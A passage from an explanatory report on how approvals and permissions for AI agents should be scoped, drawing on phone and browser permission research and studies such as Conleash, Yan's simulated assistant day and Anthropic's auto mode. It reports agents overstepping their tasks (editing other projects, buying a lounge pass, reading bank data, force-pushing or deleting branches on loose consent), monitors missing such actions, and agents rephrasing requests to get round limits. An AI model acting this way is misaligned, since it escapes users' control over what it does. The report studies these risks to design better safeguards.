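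Runtime prompts assume that the tap on "Allow" is the owner's decision. A model that answered the prompts for the owner would weaken that assumption, even if it answered perfectly. The owner may never have seen the request, but the app can keep the access until someone revokes it.

### What hasn't changed

The best argument for keeping the comparison is that people approve agents' requests under the same pressures as apps' requests. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it said that manual review can become habitual. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about worrying over permissions at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". A woman in the 2011 coffee-shop interviews described losing her worry about location access in much the same way. Another developer, with three hours to deliver some work, said they wouldn't read anything.

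Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. As on phones, showing someone a request didn't ensure that they recognised a problem with it.

Some agent permissions still resemble the old installation list. Many chatbots connect to email and calendars through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another. The person typically sees the requested access when they connect the account, before the agent has a task. Yuhao Wu and colleagues accept that install-time permissions could suit these connections. Such permissions probably keep their old weaknesses, since people must judge broad access before they know how the agent will use it.

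As on phones, a broad grant also doesn't limit what an agent uses its access for. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It had stayed within its permissions, much as a map app does when it passes on a location it was allowed to read.

These similarities mostly concern how people decide and what a broad grant permits. Paying closer attention would not reveal an instruction hidden in a file the user never saw, or restore a deleted database.

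### Which lessons carry over?

The table sorts the main phone and browser lessons by how well they fit agents. Some lessons have stronger evidence than others. There is some direct evidence of habituation with coding agents, but the finding that people rarely review old grants comes from phones and still needs testing with agents.

| Lesson from phones and browsers | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent prompts reduce attention | Transfers | The same people answer, often under more time pressure |
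| Broad permissions cover more than people expect | Transfers | A rule for one program can allow any code |
| People rarely review old grants | Probably transfers | Agents' saved rules and sessions are just as easy to forget |
| Ask when the need arises | In part | The task gives context, but the agent may ask too often or when nobody is there |
| Let people select the data | In part | This works for a known file, but not for files the agent has yet to find |
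| Make grants expire | In part | Expiry stops later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones |
| Let people refuse one permission | In part | The agent may pursue the same result another way |
| List every permission in advance | Fails for open-ended tasks | The steps depend on what the agent finds, though narrow jobs and OAuth connections are exceptions |
| Judge a request by the software's maker | Fails when the agent reads untrusted text | A stranger may have prompted the request |
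| Treat "Allow" as the owner's decision | Fails when an agent operates the phone | The agent may have tapped the button |

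## How broad and how long should an agent's approval be?

An approval should usually cover one narrow kind of action and last no longer than the task that needs it. A reusable narrow approval removes most repeated prompts. Widening it further removes only a few more prompts but lets the agent do much more. It is less certain how people would use such approvals, because researchers have tested few of them with users.

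### Four ways to approve the same test

Suppose a coding agent has changed a web program and needs approval to run the project's tests with "npm test". npm runs a project's scripts, but it can also install packages of other people's code and publish the project publicly. The developer could approve this one call, the same command for the rest of the session, every npm command, or any shell command.

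The requester is the agent in all four cases. The resource is also the same, because test code normally runs with the developer's own access to the computer unless a sandbox restricts it. The table shows the other three fields and what else each approval would permit later.

| Approval | Action | Duration | Condition | What it also permits later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This call | Running the tests once | Until the command finishes | None | Nothing |
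| This exact command | Running the tests | Until the session ends | The command must match exactly | Running tests that the agent has since rewritten |
| Every npm command | Anything npm can do | Until someone removes the rule | The agent must be working in this project | Installing a stranger's package or publishing the project |
| Any shell command | Anything the developer could type | Until someone removes the rule | The agent must be working in this project | Deleting files or sending them to another computer |

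Even the exact command is less fixed than it looks, because the agent can edit the project's files between one run and the next.

Suppose the agent runs the tests twelve times in an afternoon, installs one npm package and deletes one folder. Approving each call separately takes 14 prompts. Approving the exact test command once reduces this to three, approving every npm command to two, and approving any shell command to one. The two broader approvals each save only one more prompt, first for the installation and then for the deletion, and these are the commands most worth reading. In real sessions, an agent may add an option to test a single file, and an exact match would then fail. Claude Code's suggested rule, "npm test *", allows for such variations.

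The condition in the last two rows gives less protection than it seems to. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that tying a rule to a project limits when the rule applies but not what the agent can reach. If someone always allows a search tool in the sales project, the agent can still use it to search their whole home folder.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as those for a package manager's "run" commands, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

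### Reusing an approval only within limits

Li and colleagues built Conleash, which checks an agent's calls to outside tools. It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approved limit on all four.

In the Conleash paper's example, an agent answering a customer's question tries to search for prices, and the user allows searches within the sales folder. The agent can then search that folder again without asking, but it must ask before searching the home folder. The user has also set an absolute rule against sending files from outside the project to external recipients. If the agent compresses a private file and tries to email it, Conleash blocks the email because it tracks the data through the compression.

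Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 tool calls, out of 1,435, that went beyond what the user had approved earlier. "Always allow" caught none of these, Claude Code's auto mode caught six and Conleash caught 278.

"Always allow" was bound to score zero, because it never checks later calls. The researchers also identified the 291 calls using the definition that Conleash enforces, which favours Conleash. Going beyond an earlier approval isn't necessarily harmful, since an agent may have a good reason to work in a second folder. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals, so the 285 calls it missed weren't necessarily dangerous. The comparison does show how much an agent can do after one "always allow" answer without asking the user again.

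Conleash also delays each call. A language model first takes 4.69 seconds per call to work out the four properties, and checking the rules then takes 8.2 milliseconds, which is the paper's headline figure. For the 14 commands in the afternoon's work, that would add more than a minute, although the researchers expect to avoid most of this delay by preparing results in advance.

In a test, 16 people chose a reusable approval for 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary "always allow" option. Fifteen preferred Conleash. They also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and Conleash turned 45 into working rules but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". The sample is small and the researchers were testing their own design. Still, the result suggests that people accept reusable approvals more readily when they can see the limits, though it doesn't establish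 that they chose the right ones.

### When people write the rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested much broader rules. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

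One group approved or refused each action. A second group answered prompts only for the ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

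| Result | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of the excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of the excessive actions approved, when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

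After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that the group with standing rules had a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automated review was 14.5 points, but this was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time. Yan had preregistered the main comparisons, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data.

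The rules blocked little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

The difference may be partly because cautious people chose "never", so that only more permissive people saw the prompts, but this can't explain all of it. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants saw a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the study didn't test this.

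The private-information rule shows how hard it is to decide in advance. Both actions in that category went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only ten of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what the assistant would request, just as people reading an install-time list didn't know how an app would use its access.

People may also have wanted some of the actions that Yan labels excessive. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful. Because no real money or messages were at stake, some participants may have allowed more than they usually would.

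The study had no formal ethics review because Yan, its only author, had no access to an ethics board. Participants gave informed consent, and the assistant used no real accounts. Assignment to groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people solely for the group with standing rules. Those recruits didn't create the gap, which was larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people in the original, randomly assigned sample. But only 16 of those 94 had standing rules, which is surprisingly few if people were equally likely to be assigned to each group. Some people may have abandoned the version with rules before finishing.

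Conleash's participants were more willing to commit themselves than Yan's, perhaps because they set each limit while looking at a particular request. The two studies differed in participants and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Software that applies earlier answers

Another approach is to have software predict a person's next answer from their previous ones. Yuhao Wu and colleagues asked 205 Americans whether an assistant could share specific data, such as a tax number with a tax service. People could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for this time only. The researchers then used a language model to predict a person's answers from their background, their earlier answers, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly.

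The predictor matched 85.1% of people's answers. People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so allowing every request would have matched 69%. Accuracy was 66.9% when the predictor had none of a person's earlier answers and 77.7% when it had their answers about one to four tasks. The predictor would have allowed 15% of requests for data that people never wanted to share.

When the researchers accepted only confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of the requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the predictor would handle 259, about 15 of them incorrectly, and leave 741 to the user.

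Even that coverage is overstated, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers. On average, people gave those answers to about 45% of requests and wanted the assistant to ask again next time for the rest. If the rest still need a prompt, the confident predictions cover only about 12% of all requests.

Like the phone classifier, the predictor learns people's mistakes. In the study, 97% of participants shared more than a task required at least once. When people wrongly thought a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time.

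Anthropic's auto mode checks whether the user's messages authorize an action, rather than predicting what the user would choose. In tests Anthropic reported in March 2026, it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether earlier consent covered it. When one user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. It acknowledges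 that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

People also sometimes contradict their earlier answers about what an assistant may do. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about the same kinds of action. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said the assistant should never take. Treating their first answers as final would have blocked those 24 actions, but treating the approvals as a pattern would have removed the limits they had originally set.

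*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system for comparing such designs, in which researchers can change how much the user decides and how much software decides. The team tried six designs in three scenarios, with three programs simulating users. User input improved privacy and security, and help from a model reduced the effort required, but no design was best in every case. Simulated users make it easy to try many designs, including with a user who grows tired of prompts, but they can't be used to measure how quickly real people tire.

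### Which ideas from phones and browsers have researchers tested?

Phones and browsers suggest five further ways to limit an agent's approvals. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Idea | Closest model | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that last for one task | Chrome's activeTab | Technical tests, but no test with users |
| Expiry after a set time | Safari's one-day grant | Inferred |
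| Selection as consent | Photo picker | One small user test of choosing limits; choosing data is inferred |
| Limits on asking | Chrome's quiet prompts | Partly tested in Yan's simulated day |
| Reports of past use | iPhone location reminders | Inferred |

A task-length grant suits an agent better than a session grant, because Michael and Roesner found that an old Claude Cowork session could regain its permissions months later. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a technical version of the task-length grant, in which researchers list the actions and resources each task may use and the service checks every request against the list before carrying it out. In one variant, the agent must also prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen credential is useless on its own. That variant passed all eight planned checks, including one for an action outside the list and one for a stolen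 credential.

Those checks show that software can enforce a list, but the researchers wrote the list themselves. In ordinary use, someone or something has to derive it from the user's request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the request as the authorization. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the agent may do exactly that, and no permission remains afterwards. This works well for a precise request, but not all requests are precise. In Anthropic's example of the deleted branches, the user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only those on their own computer. No system can derive a precise limit from a request that doesn't contain one, so it would have to ask the user.

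Time limits on approval suit agents poorly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a credential can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. Asking people to renew approval too often may lead them to choose a broad "remember my approval" option. A ten-minute permission to delete files could also let an agent make thousands of deletions, so a limit on the number of uses would protect more. The paper suggests such limits, along with revoking access when something relevant changes, but doesn't test either measure.

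Overlapping permissions can also keep access open after one of them expires. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, warns that removing one permission may leave the access in place if another still covers it. In the npm example, the session approval for "npm test" would expire, but an old rule allowing every npm command would still let the agent run the tests. A useful list of permissions would therefore show what an agent can still do, not just which rules exist.

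Selecting a file for an agent should limit its access just as selecting a photo limits an app's, if the system enforces the choice. But people may not know what the agent needs. Yuhao Wu and colleagues had participants choose the data that each task required. Even when participants correctly recognised that some data was unnecessary, they agreed to share it 38% of the time once the assistant requested it. Selection would help only if the agent couldn't ask for more right after. AC4A has people describe access in words, such as the calendar for July, and then check the permission that a model drafts. That avoids a long menu, but people could approve the draft as carelessly as they would a permission prompt.

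One reason to limit how often an agent may ask is to save people's attention for important requests. With Yan's automated review, participants saw ten prompts instead of 18, but they approved a slightly larger share of the excessive actions, 46% compared with 40%. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter within a session of about 11 minutes. The benefit might appear only after days of use, once people who see every request have grown tired.

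A limit on repeated requests can also keep an agent from wearing someone down after a refusal, much as phones stop an app from prompting again. Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent after repeated blocks and brings in the user, but Anthropic has not published evidence for the limits it chose. An agent could get around a limit on identical requests by rephrasing them, so the limit would have to count attempts at the same result.

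Yan suggests two ways to reduce prompts without a broad rule. After a user approves several messages to one person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person alone, and keep asking about new recipients. For an action that the user can undo, it could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels. Neither has been tested with users. The first would need care because users may have approved the earlier messages out of fatigue. Asking them to confirm the new rule guards against that only if they read it.

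Reports of past use have the least direct support. The phone experiment with 23 people suggests that showing someone how often an app used its access can lead them to restrict that access. An agent could give a more specific report. It might say that, under a rule allowing every npm command, it had run 200 tests, installed six packages and published nothing, and offer to replace the rule with one that allows only tests. That could remove permissions that nobody needs, but users would have to review the report on top of everything else the agent produces. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as a model's work but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.
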